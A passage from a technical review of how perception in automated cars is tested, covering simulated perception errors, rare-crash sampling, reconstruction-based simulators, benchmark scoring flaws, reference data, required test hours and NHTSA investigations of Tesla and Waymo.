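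3. They sorted the labelled objects by position and visibility. The positions form a grid around the car, with rings 10 metres deep cut into 30-degree sectors, and nuScenes supplies four levels of visibility.
4. For each combination, they estimated how detection changes from one step to the next, and the average and spread of the position errors.
5. In a simulator, they applied these estimates to every true object and passed the result to Apollo's planner.
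6. They counted the runs in which the car came within a metre of the other road user, which they treated as being as serious as a collision.

The fourth step preserves the correlation between detections over time. Suppose that in one part of the grid an object is detected in 1,000 time steps, 50 of which are followed by a miss, and missed in 250, 50 of which are followed by a detection. The chance of losing a detected object is then 50/1,000, or 5%, and the chance of finding a missed one is 50/250, or 20%. The detection rate is 80%, and the average gap in detection lasts five steps. If the model instead drew each step independently at 80%, the average gap would last only 1.25 steps, and the 2020 experiments suggest that the planner would perform far better.

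Many parts of the grid contain few objects, so the team supplemented sparse cells with data from neighbouring cells. A cell with no data takes the average of the cells around it.

One study compared three sensor sets: a front camera, a lidar, and a camera, lidar and radar together. The simulated car drove through each of three scenarios 500 times with each set. With the camera alone, it came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99% of runs and of a slow vehicle ahead in 62%. The rate fell to 59% when the pedestrian and the slow vehicle appeared together, because the car drove more slowly. With the other two sensor sets, it never came that close.

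The camera model detected the jaywalking pedestrian about as often as the lidar model did. The danger came from errors in position, which prevented the planner from predicting the collision. Comparing the two sensors by recall would not have revealed this difference.

The size of the difference is less reliable, for two reasons. With a 10-metre matching limit, a report 9 metres from the pedestrian counts as a detection with a large error, whereas under the nuScenes rules it would count as a miss and a ghost. The model also draws a new position error at every step. A real camera that overestimates a pedestrian's distance probably does so for several frames in a row, so the distance is wrong but the path is fairly steady. Independent errors make the pedestrian appear to jump about, which may be harder for a planner to handle.

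The chain also can't describe gaps shorter than half a second, because the labels are that far apart. If a simulator ran the same chain ten times a second, its gaps would last a fifth as long as the real ones.

The model also never produces ghost objects or wrong labels, so it could not reproduce the changing labels in the Tempe crash. 500 runs without a near miss only show, with 95% confidence, that the near-miss rate is below about 0.6%.

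To validate a model of perception errors, Piazzoni and colleagues require that the car behave with the model as it would with the real perception system. Checking this for a model fitted to real data takes physical tests. They had no car to test for their own model, which describes a hypothetical car with Apollo's software and the sensors of the nuScenes vehicles. An easier check, which they consider less effective, is whether the simulated errors have the same size and distribution as the real ones.

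### Making rare crashes happen

Five hundred runs are far too few to test a good detector. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives the example of a detector that finds an obstacle in 99% of images and takes 20 images a second. If a crash happens only when the detector misses the obstacle for a full second, the chance of a crash is 0.01²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰, so nobody can run enough simulations to see one.

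Importance sampling avoids the wait. The tester makes misses more common than they really are, and then gives each crash a weight that corrects for this:

weight = probability of the run with the real miss rates / probability of the run with the raised ones.

Suppose the real miss rate is 1% and three misses in a row cause a crash, so the true crash probability is one in a million. If the tester raises the miss rate to 50%, one run in eight crashes. Each crash has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million, and an eighth of that is one in a million, the true probability. The tester can estimate it from a few dozen runs instead of many millions.

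A flat 50% miss rate fails on long sequences because it produces many misses that have nothing to do with the crash, such as when the obstacle is still far away. Each of these misses makes the run less realistic and reduces its weight in the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore use simulations to find where to raise the miss rate. They run 100 simulations, pick out the few in which the cars came closest, and adjust the miss rate at each distance to make such runs more likely. After ten rounds, they use 100 new runs for the estimate.

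The method was tested on a scenario in which a car follows another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind, until the car in front brakes abruptly. The detector was YOLOv3, trained on KITTI. A small neural network replaced the detector and predicted the chance of detection from an obstacle's type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion.

| Miss rates used in the simulation | Crashes | Estimated chance of a crash |
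|---|---|---|
| The detector's own | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| 50% everywhere | 748 of 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned | 52 of 100 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The learned rates left detection almost unchanged at safe distances and lowered it only where a failure to brake would cause a crash. The estimates with a flat 50% rate were unusable. They rose by a factor of more than 10,000 when the number of runs went from 100 to 1,000, and were still far from the estimate with the learned rates.

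The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is not a believable crash probability either. The stand-in network learned from single images, so for a given obstacle position and visibility, it treats misses in successive frames as independent. If the detector were blind to one car in 1,000, the true probability would be about 200 billion times higher than the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that KITTI's labels leave out factors such as weather and time of day, and that the method depends on a well-calibrated error model.

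The method is more useful for finding crashes than for estimating their rate, because engineers can study 52 plausible crashes in detail. It would also work with an error model that takes the previous step into account, such as Piazzoni and colleagues' model, and that combination would address the main weakness of both papers.

### Driving through a reconstructed recording

An error model contains only the mistakes that its designer thought of. Running the real perception software avoids this, but it needs sensor data for positions where the car never drove. Game-like simulators such as CARLA generate this data from scratch, and the images look artificial.

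Many newer simulators instead reconstruct the scene from a recorded drive. A neural radiance field is a neural network trained on the recorded images to predict the colour and density of any point in the scene, which allows the scene to be drawn from new camera positions. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as a very large number of small coloured blobs, which are faster to draw. Both techniques can model moving vehicles separately from the background, so a tester can move, remove or add them.

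In *Cam2Sim* (2026), a camera-based driving system behaved more like it did in real reference runs when it received Gaussian-splatting images instead of CARLA's ordinary ones, though the test covered a single urban scenario. Such reconstructions have to fill in surfaces that no camera saw when the simulated car leaves the recorded path. *Apollo World* (2026) mentions distorted images from new viewpoints and inserted objects that do not match their surroundings. Other simulators generate video with a neural network. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), Nvidia's version is about as realistic as a reconstruction near the recorded path and ranks driving systems in the same order.

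### Cars that crash into what they have detected

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) stages imminent crashes in reconstructions of 14 nuScenes recordings. It removes the moving road users and places one vehicle so that it and the ego vehicle would collide after about four seconds if nobody reacted. This vehicle is either stationary in the ego vehicle's lane, approaching head-on in that lane, or crossing from the side. At each step the simulator renders the camera images, the driving system plans a path, and a simple model of the car follows it.

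The team tested UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end systems that plan from camera images and also report the objects they detect. It also tested an optional correction step that shifts the planned path away from those objects. For comparison, it built a crude planner that uses the same detections and brakes for anything less than two seconds ahead. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

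| Planner | Stationary vehicle | Oncoming | From the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, uncorrected | 88% | 98% | 80% |
| VAD, uncorrected | 96% | 100% | 82% |
| UniAD, corrected | 35% | 92% | 79% |
| VAD, corrected | 29% | 74% | 50% |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Braking rule with VAD's detections | 6% | 100% | 100% |

The braking rule avoided more than 90% of the collisions with stationary vehicles, so the detections were good enough to prevent most of them. UniAD and VAD drove into vehicles they had detected. The rule doesn't help against the other two threats, because braking alone can't prevent a head-on collision.

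Ljungbergh and colleagues also checked whether the rendered images had misled the systems. When rendered images replaced the real ones in the original recordings, UniAD's NDS fell from 0.490 to 0.489 and VAD's from 0.449 to 0.413. In the staged scenarios, both systems usually detected the threatening vehicle when it was 5 to 25 metres away.

A later comparison in *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is much less favourable. UniAD's mAP was 0.380 on real images and 0.125 on images from NeuroNCAP's renderer, even on the recorded path. Li, Zhao and colleagues were comparing the renderer with their own simulator and used different scenes. Ljungbergh and colleagues had also counted only objects within VAD's 30-metre range and left out pedestrians, so both results may be right. The conclusion about stationary vehicles still holds, because the braking rule used the same rendered images. However,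 a planner inside a network also uses information that is not in the object list, and faults in the images could have disturbed that information.

### When the simulator causes the crash

*RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one kind of image fault can matter. A recording usually shows only some sides of another car. If the tester turns that car around or has it cut in, the simulator has to draw sides that no camera recorded, and the car can appear torn or full of holes. *RECAST* replaced the damaged car with a complete 3D car generated from a single image.

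The same planner ran through 54 situations twice, once with an ordinary reconstruction of the other car and once with a complete one. The situations were set in nine scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, and the other car cut in, approached head-on or stood facing the ego vehicle. Only the other car's appearance differed between the two sets of runs, since the collision check used identical boxes. The planner avoided a collision in 12 of 54 runs with the ordinary reconstruction and in 34 with the complete car. The 95% interval for the difference is 26 to 56 percentage points.

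A tester who used only the ordinary reconstruction would have blamed the planner for those extra crashes. Complete cars from two other generators gave 30 and 33 collision-free runs on the same background, so the car's completeness seems to be the important factor. The experiment doesn't show which result is closer to reality, because nobody drove these situations with real cars. A clean generated car might be easier to recognise than a real one in poor light.

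Traffic can also produce false failures. In most reconstructions, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle drives more slowly than the human driver did, the car behind runs into it. Li and colleagues tested four end-to-end planners in 656 pairs of simulated drives, one drive in each pair with replayed traffic and the other with vehicles that brake for obstacles.

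| Collisions | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Planner not at fault | 195 | 9 |
| Planner at fault | 113 | 139 |

Almost all the collisions that disappeared were rear-end ones, and few followed hard braking by the ego vehicle. The rise in at-fault collisions could be due to chance.

Reactive traffic is the better default, but it can hide the harm that ghost objects do. Simulated drivers who almost always brake in time make a needless hard stop look harmless, and AETHER's rules don't count it as the planner's fault when a faster vehicle hits the car from behind. Li and colleagues say they have not tested whether their traffic matches real driving. A test of ghost objects should therefore count needless hard braking instead of relying on collisions.

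AETHER also marks which simulation steps have images good enough to trust. The team moved the simulated car sideways from its recorded path and measured how much detection accuracy the planners kept. UniAD kept at least 94% of its accuracy up to 3 metres, while VAD kept 96% at 2 metres but only 88% at 3. A step counts as trusted if the car is within the planner's sideways limit and its heading is within 10 degrees of the recorded one. The team applied UniAD's limit to two of the four planners because they had no measured limit.

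With reactive traffic, 64% of the at-fault collisions happened in trusted steps. The team attributes these to the planners and reports the other 36% separately. This is sensible, but "trusted" means only that detection is about as good as in images rendered along the recorded path. UniAD's mAP on those rendered images was 0.265, compared with 0.380 on real images, so a trusted step can still be harder than a real one. The trust limit also misses some changes in driving performance. When the car started 3 metres to the side, UniAD's driving score was half its usual value, although its detections had hardly changed.

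### A benchmark that a blind car nearly passes

The way a test computes its score can mislead even when the images and traffic are realistic. Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark, tests end-to-end systems on 220 short routes in CARLA. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, the score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that finishes after hitting a pedestrian therefore scores 50, the same as one that stops safely halfway. The same system can also get two different scores, because one version of the rules multiplies in a penalty for driving too slowly and another reports speed separately.

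*Comfortably Stuck* (October 2026), by Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues from BMW and two universities, found more serious flaws. It examined the controller that turns a planned path into steering. When the direction to the next point on the route requires less steering than the system's own path, the controller uses the route direction instead. In some scenarios this happened in more than half of all frames. This can correct a drifting car, but it can also cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

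They turned this feature off and repeated a ten-route version of the test. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. They also ran a car that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers along the route. It scored 48.6, within five points of both systems under the default rules. Ten routes is a small sample, but a perception engineer can learn very little from a score that a car can nearly match without using its sensors.

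The benchmark also gave the systems route directions in an unfamiliar form. The next route point was typically 5 metres ahead in training, but 65 metres ahead in the test for UniAD. When the route points more closely matched the training data, UniAD recovered only to 26.1 and VAD rose to 59.3.

Bench2Drive's comfort score had several programming errors, including a mix-up of degrees and radians. It also awarded points for each second, so a stationary car kept earning them. Across eight systems, the correlation between comfort and time spent standing still was 0.97. Fixing the errors and scoring comfort by distance instead reduced the correlation to 0.06.

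These faults may also explain some of the disagreement between offline scores and simulated driving in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, which used published Bench2Drive results.

### Systems without an object list

End-to-end systems limit the choice of test methods. A system that goes straight from images to a path produces no object list, so testers can't corrupt one with a perception error model or adaptively sample missed detections. They have to generate sensor data instead, with all the difficulties described above.

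Many end-to-end systems do have intermediate outputs, such as the detections of UniAD and VAD, and engineers can score them like any other object list. Qiao and colleagues built nuCarla, a dataset of CARLA images in the nuScenes format, partly so that researchers can train and check such outputs inside the simulator. The table shows how the lack of such outputs affects several requirements from earlier sections.

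| Requirement | With a detection output | With only a planned path |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a pedestrian at 50 metres | Measure recall at that distance | Check that the car begins to slow down in time |
| Place the pedestrian within 50 cm | Compare with reference positions | Check how much room the car leaves; the position error itself is unknown |
| Report no ghost that causes hard braking | Count ghosts in the perception zone | Count hard braking on an empty road |
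| Do not change an object's label from frame to frame | Check a temporal-logic formula | No equivalent, though sudden changes of plan may be a sign |
| Stop for a pedestrian on a crossing | Drive the scenario in simulation | Drive the scenario in simulation |

The middle column is weaker evidence for UniAD than it would be for a car whose planner acts on the detections. In the Markov chains, the controller acted on the reported label, but UniAD's planner receives the network's internal signals, and the detections are a side output. The NeuroNCAP results show how far the planner's behavior can diverge from the detections. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also noticed that UniAD perceives well but that its planner makes little use of this.

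The link between detection and driving performance is sometimes stronger. For example, SparseDrive's collision rate fell after a change to its detection training. But in an end-to-end system, a good detection score shows that the network contains information about the objects, not that the planner uses it, and a bad score doesn't prove that the planner lacks that information.

Testers can check how perception affects driving by running a scenario twice, with and without a pedestrian. Reconstruction-based simulators make this possible because they can remove one object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. If the planned path is the same both times, the system did not react to the pedestrian. The comparison needs no list of detected objects, but it can't show whether the system failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them and did not respond.

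Behaviour tests also have to report more than an average score, because very different failures can produce the same average. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) describes a driving system, built on a video-generating model, that scored 2.38 against oncoming vehicles in NeuroNCAP. The benchmark gives 5 points for avoiding a collision and up to 4 for reducing the impact speed. A system could score 2.38 by avoiding about 48% of the vehicles and hitting the rest at full speed, or by hitting every vehicle at about 40% of full speed. Only the second result would suggest that the system noticed every vehicle.

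Pedestrians are the hardest case for behaviour tests. NeuroNCAP leaves them out because its renderer can draw only rigid objects. AETHER includes them, and a model fitted to real crossings in nuScenes determines when they cross, based on the ego vehicle's speed and distance. UniAD's detection output included 69% of the inserted pedestrians. When the car fails to brake for an undetected pedestrian, the tester can't tell whether UniAD would also have missed a real person there. With a system that outputs only a path, the tester would not know which pedestrians it had missed.

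## Test data, reference measurements and how much testing is enough

A tester knows where every pedestrian is in a simulator because the tester put them there, but on a real road someone has to measure their positions, and those measurements have errors of their own.

### Where reference data come from

Most reference data, like the boxes in nuScenes, come from the car's own recordings. Annotators usually start from the output of software that processes the recording afterwards. This software can use later frames to interpret earlier ones, which software in a moving car can't do. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, for example, it can trace them back to the first frame in which a few laser pulses hit them. Hoss and colleagues compare this method with other sources of reference data.

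| Source | Advantage | Typical errors and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels on the car's recordings | Needs no extra equipment | Leaves out most objects hidden from the car's sensors |
| Offline software without annotators | Much cheaper | Lower quality than labels that people have checked |
| Better sensors on the same car | Can reveal faults in the car's own sensors | Automated cars often carry the best sensors already |
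| Satellite positioning on the other road user | Accurate to a few centimetres | Degrades near buildings and trees and in tunnels; covers only people and vehicles that carry a receiver |
| Drone | Few hidden objects | Treetops and bridges block the view |
| Roadside sensors | Can cover a large area | Work only where someone has installed them |

Labels drawn on a sensor's own data can't reveal a fault in how that sensor is mounted. If a lidar points two degrees too far to the left, it places an object 50 metres away about 1.75 metres from its true position, and the labels are wrong by the same amount.

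Satellite receivers on a test track would probably be the best choice for a test based on the Tempe crash. However, a pedestrian has to wear the receiver as a backpack, which changes how they look to the car's sensors and can affect the result. A drone would be better for measuring how often a car misses people behind parked vans in ordinary traffic.

### When the reference is wrong

Timing errors are easy to overlook. If the clocks of a drone and a car differ by 0.05 seconds and the car is travelling at 10 m/s, the reference distance to a pedestrian is wrong by 50 cm, which is the entire error that the pedestrian crossing requirement allows.

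The reference can also contain ghosts, which are recorded objects that don't exist. Suppose a detector misses one object in 100,000, and the reference has one ghost for every 10,000 real objects. In a test with a million real objects, comparing the detector's output with the reference gives about 110 apparent misses, of which only 10 are real. People can identify the real misses by looking at the recording of each one.

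Comparing the detector's output with the annotators' labels doesn't reveal objects that are missing from both. If the detector misses ten objects, and distance or dark clothing also hides five of them from the annotators, the measured miss rate will be about half the true one. Labels made from the car's own data are especially prone to this error, because whatever hid an object from the detector may also have hidden it from the annotator.

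Hoss and colleagues note that such errors may be too rare to matter in a small research test, but that testers are more likely to encounter them over the distances needed for a safety argument.

### Choosing the scenarios

ISO/PAS 21448 uses the term "triggering events" for conditions that can set off dangerous behaviour, such as low sun blinding a camera. Experts can search for these events systematically, as one team did for the camera and lidar of an emergency braking system, and engineers can search recordings from large fleets. Hoss and colleagues expect a good test plan to need both, because experts can miss events they don't think of and recordings include only events that have already happened. Engineers can also take an ordinary driving scenario, assume it ended in a crash, and work backwards to the perception errors that must have caused it.

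To test a condition such as rain, engineers first express it as a quantity, for example rainfall in millimetres per hour, and then choose values like 2 and 10 mm/h. A detector that passes at both values may still fail at 5 mm/h, because a neural network's output can change sharply with small changes in the weather.

Ten test conditions with four levels each give about a million combinations. Combinatorial testing covers every pair of levels from different conditions at least once, which takes only a few dozen tests here. But it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as low sun, a wet road and a white lorry.

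Some weaknesses come from what the network happened to learn, and a list of weather conditions would not reveal them. The world also changes after engineers have written the list. If developers run the same test set after every software change, they gradually tune the software to it, and its score rises more than its actual performance.

### Measuring coverage

*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways of measuring whether a set of scenarios is good enough and sorts the metrics into six types. The examples in the table apply them to the pedestrian crossing.

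| Type | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether a description contains everything the analysis needs | It states the pedestrian's speed and the lighting |
| Criticality | How dangerous the scenario is | Time left before a collision |
| Coverage | How much of the operational design domain the scenarios address | Crossings at night and in rain are included |
| Diversity | How much the scenarios differ from one another | A hundred near-identical crossings add little |
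| Exposure | How likely a car is to meet the scenario | Occupied crossings per hour of driving |
| Complexity | How hard the scenario is for a driver or a system | A crowd instead of one person |

Coverage is the metric closest to a measure of whether there has been enough testing, but its value depends on how finely engineers divide the domain. If they distinguish four kinds of weather, three levels of light and five types of road, and have a scenario for each of the 60 combinations, coverage is 100%. If they then split rain into light and heavy, and all their rain scenarios were light, they have covered only 60 of 75 combinations, so coverage falls to 80% even though the tests are the same.

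Completeness has a similar problem. De Gelder and colleagues explain that the colour of the car in front belongs in a scenario description only if the system's response depends on it. With a neural network, nobody knows in advance which details affect the response. De Gelder and colleagues found no agreed definition of completeness and no established way to measure it, and they call for more work on validating, combining and standardising the metrics in general. The metrics are useful for finding gaps in a test plan, but a high value is weak evidence that none remain.

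### Six hundred thousand hours without an error

If dangerous errors occur at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit, a tester needs to run enough hours without an error that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. With r set to the limit, that requires rT = 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05.

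The motorway calculation by Oboril and colleagues allowed 5 dangerous misses per million hours, so

T = 3 / (5 × 10⁻⁶) = 600,000 hours.

One car would have to drive non-stop for 68 years. If a single error occurs during the test, the required driving time rises to about 950,000 hours, or 108 years.

Even a system that meets the limit may fail such a test. If its true error rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 600,000 hours without an error. Its true rate has to be a tenth of the limit for that chance to reach about 75%.

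Stricter targets require much longer tests. Hoss and colleagues cite a target of 10 million hours between dangerous perception failures, which takes 30 million error-free hours to show, and another of a billion hours, which takes 3 billion.

Large fleets can now drive enough hours to test against the motorway limit. The robotaxi company Waymo was driving about two million miles a week in late 2025, according to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is 100,000 hours a week, or 600,000 hours in six weeks, although mostly not on motorways.

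The reference data are harder to get. The nuScenes dataset contains about 5.6 hours of labelled driving, and 600,000 hours is more than 100,000 times as much. Without a reference, a missed object that causes no crash leaves no record.

Testing also starts over with each new software version, but perception is easier to retest than the whole car. If engineers keep the raw sensor data, they can run the new version on the old recordings, as long as the sensors and their positions stay the same.

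### What sampling and extrapolation can save

Showing directly that a system meets the model's limit of one serious crash per million hours would take 3 million crash-free hours. The 600,000-hour test is five times shorter because it relies on the exposure figure, so it is too short if misses and dangerous situations tend to coincide.

Stratified sampling means dividing driving into conditions, testing each one separately, and weighting the results by exposure. Its main benefit is that engineers can stage rare situations instead of waiting for them. In the blocked-lane example from BMW's framework, the car is allowed to fail in at most one encounter in two million, and showing that it meets this limit takes 6 million error-free encounters. Collecting them would take 300 million hours on the road, where one occurs every 50 hours, but only 100,000 hours on a test track that stages one a minute.

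But the number of trials hasn't changed, and the trials have to vary as much as real encounters do. Driving at the same parked car 6 million times would show only that the vehicle can detect that car.

Stratified sampling doesn't reduce the amount of error-free testing needed if engineers know nothing about where the errors are. Suppose 10% of driving happens at night, but only 5% of the test does. Because all the errors might happen at night, the test would need to be twice as long to support the same limit on the error rate as a test that matches real driving. Giving some conditions less time shortens the test only if other evidence shows that they are safer.

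The method also depends on the list of conditions being complete. Suppose an unlisted condition occurs in one of every 100,000 hours of driving, and the detector makes one dangerous miss per hour in it. That condition alone adds 10 dangerous misses per million hours, twice the limit. A thousand hours of random recording would have about a 1% chance of including it.

Extrapolation uses frequent, harmless errors to estimate the rate of rare, dangerous ones. Suppose a crash happens only if the detector misses an object for 14 frames in a row, and recordings show that half of the remaining runs of misses end after each frame. Then about one run in 8,200 should reach 14 frames. But if one run in 1,000 comes from an object that the detector never finds, runs that long are about nine times as common as predicted. A test with 500 runs would contain no such object about 60% of the time, and its data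 would then fit the prediction well even though the prediction is wrong.

Engineers can also use what they already believe about the system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes research that applies conservative Bayesian inference to records of human drivers taking over from automated cars. The method starts with a limited belief and assumes the least favourable case consistent with it. Suppose engineers can justify being 90% sure, before the test, that the rate is at most 1 per million hours. The least favourable case is that the rate is exactly 1 if they are right and just over 5 if they are wrong. About 190,000 error-free hours then raise their confidence that the rate is below 5 from 90% to 95%. This is less than a third of 600,000, but the initial 90% confidence also needs evidence.

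### Sensors that check one another

In *Assessing the Safety of Environment Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles* (2020), Berk, Schubert and colleagues propose setting reliability requirements for each sensor instead of for perception as a whole. They argue that this could make the amount of testing needed for validation feasible.

Testing sensors separately can take far less data than testing them together. Suppose a car with two sensors overlooks an object only if both miss it, and the permitted rate is one object in 100 million. Testing the pair directly takes 300 million objects without a shared miss. If the sensors fail independently, it is enough for each to miss fewer than one object in 10,000, and testing each on 30,000 objects without a miss can show this.

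Berk and colleagues also suggested a way to find each sensor's misses without labels, which Hoss and colleagues call a k-out-of-n vote. If most of the sensors report an object, the majority serves as the reference, and the test records a miss for any sensor that did not report it. Suppose three sensors each independently miss one object in 1,000. Among a million objects, the test will record about 1,000 misses for each sensor, which is almost exactly the true number. The vote will be wrong only about three times, when two sensors miss the same object.

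In principle, carmakers could run such a vote in customers' cars over billions of kilometres, but when Hoss and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no published description of anyone doing it with real vehicle data.

Medical researchers have long estimated the accuracy of several imperfect diagnostic tests without knowing which patients have the condition. They infer each test's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the tests. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) applies this approach to a lane-keeping system already on sale and traces it to a method from 1980. Three yes-or-no tests can produce eight combinations of results, which gives seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns: a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each test, and how common the condition is. The frequencies are therefore just enough to estimate the unknowns if the tests' errors are independent.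 Shared errors add unknowns, so researchers then need more tests, several different groups of patients, or further assumptions.

### When two sensors fail for the same reason

Two sensors that each miss one object in 10,000 will both miss the same object once in 100 million if their errors are independent. Now suppose that 1% of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both, such as heavy spray from a lorry. The chance of a shared miss is then

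0.01 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a million,

a hundred times higher, although neither sensor has become any worse. Improving the sensors' separate errors would make almost no difference.

To show that fewer than 1% of one sensor's misses are shared with the other, engineers need about 300 recorded misses by the first sensor, all of objects that the second detected. If the first sensor misses one object in 10,000, that takes 3 million objects. To show that the pair misses close to one object in 100 million, they have to show that less than about 0.01% of misses are shared, which takes 30,000 recorded misses, or 300 million objects. Testing the pair directly would take as many objects, so showing independence from road data alone doesn't reduce the testing needed.

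The vote is also least reliable when sensors miss the same object. If two of three sensors miss an object, the third sensor's detection looks false. Engineers can find these cases by having people check the apparent false detections. An object that every sensor misses leaves no trace in the data, whether there are two sensors or three.

A separate reference, such as a drone, can reveal objects that several sensors miss at once. It is expensive, so it is best used in conditions likely to affect several sensors together, such as fog or spray. Engineers can also choose sensors that work on different physical principles, which makes shared misses less common but doesn't eliminate them, because rain affects cameras, lidar and radar, though to different degrees.

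### Investigations and recalls

#### Tesla in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision, using only cameras to detect the road ahead. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and added software that is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD software in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that covers about 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact.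 Tesla's responses revealed more crashes, and in each one the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update to the warning software in June 2024. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The investigation was still open in July 2026, and NHTSA had not concluded whether there was a defect. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and requests comparable test data if those figures do not exist.

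Any list of triggering events would include glare, so the gap was probably in measuring how much glare impairs detection and how reliably the warning software detects that decline. The case may also involve a shared cause, since glare that hides a car ahead can also affect the warning if the warning software depends on the same cameras.

#### Waymo and gates

In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo's driverless cars, partly because they had hit gates and chains. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven such collisions that NHTSA had cited and nine more that Waymo reported later, none with injuries. Waymo had identified these barriers as a weakness before the investigation began. It updated all its cars between 7 November and 26 December 2024, and in May 2025 it formally recalled the old software on 1,212 vehicles. NHTSA closed the investigation in July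 2025, citing this recall and an earlier one, as Shepardson (2025) reported in *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*.

The recall report attributes the collisions to how the cars detected the barriers "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection". It does not separate the two, so the collisions can't all be counted as perception errors. They still show a limit of tests that use lists of road users. A detector could score perfectly on such a test without having to find a chain across a driveway, because a chain is not a road user.

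#### Waymo and closed lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars that passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April and seven that drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The software failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo stopped freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June, and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

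The problem recurred in eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo changed the software again on 6 November, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, and three days later three cars entered lanes closed off by cones. None of these 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November it filed a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of the month it was still working on a permanent remedy.

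Any tests Waymo ran in June did not show how often the updated cars would still enter closed lanes. Closures vary widely in their signs, cones and layout, so a car that handles the recorded incidents correctly may fail at another site.

Other recalls concern the software's response or its false alarms. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that detected a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slowed down but did not stop, so better detection would not have helped. The robotaxi company Zoox recalled software that, according to NHTSA, may have wrongly anticipated collisions and braked too hard.

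### Why these records give no error rates

Investigations start from crashes and complaints, so they omit nearly all the misses that harmed nobody. The crash count can also be too low. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

The amount of driving is also often missing. In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for its cars' monthly mileage by model and driving mode. Those figures would give crashes per mile, but testing the cameras requires crashes per mile in conditions such as glare or fog. A growing fleet also encounters more closed lanes, so the number of incidents can rise while the rate falls. Waymo's recalls are compatible with its claim, reported by Rivers, that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

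For frequent faults that end in a collision, the records can give a rough lower bound on the rate. Waymo's software had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA, so its 16 known collisions with gates and chains amount to at least one per 6 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is now lower, Waymo would need to drive about 19 million miles without another such collision, which would take about ten weeks at its 2025 pace. It would need no reference data, because a collision with a gate leaves evidence. The calculation doesn't work for cases where the software missed a gate but the car didn't hit it.
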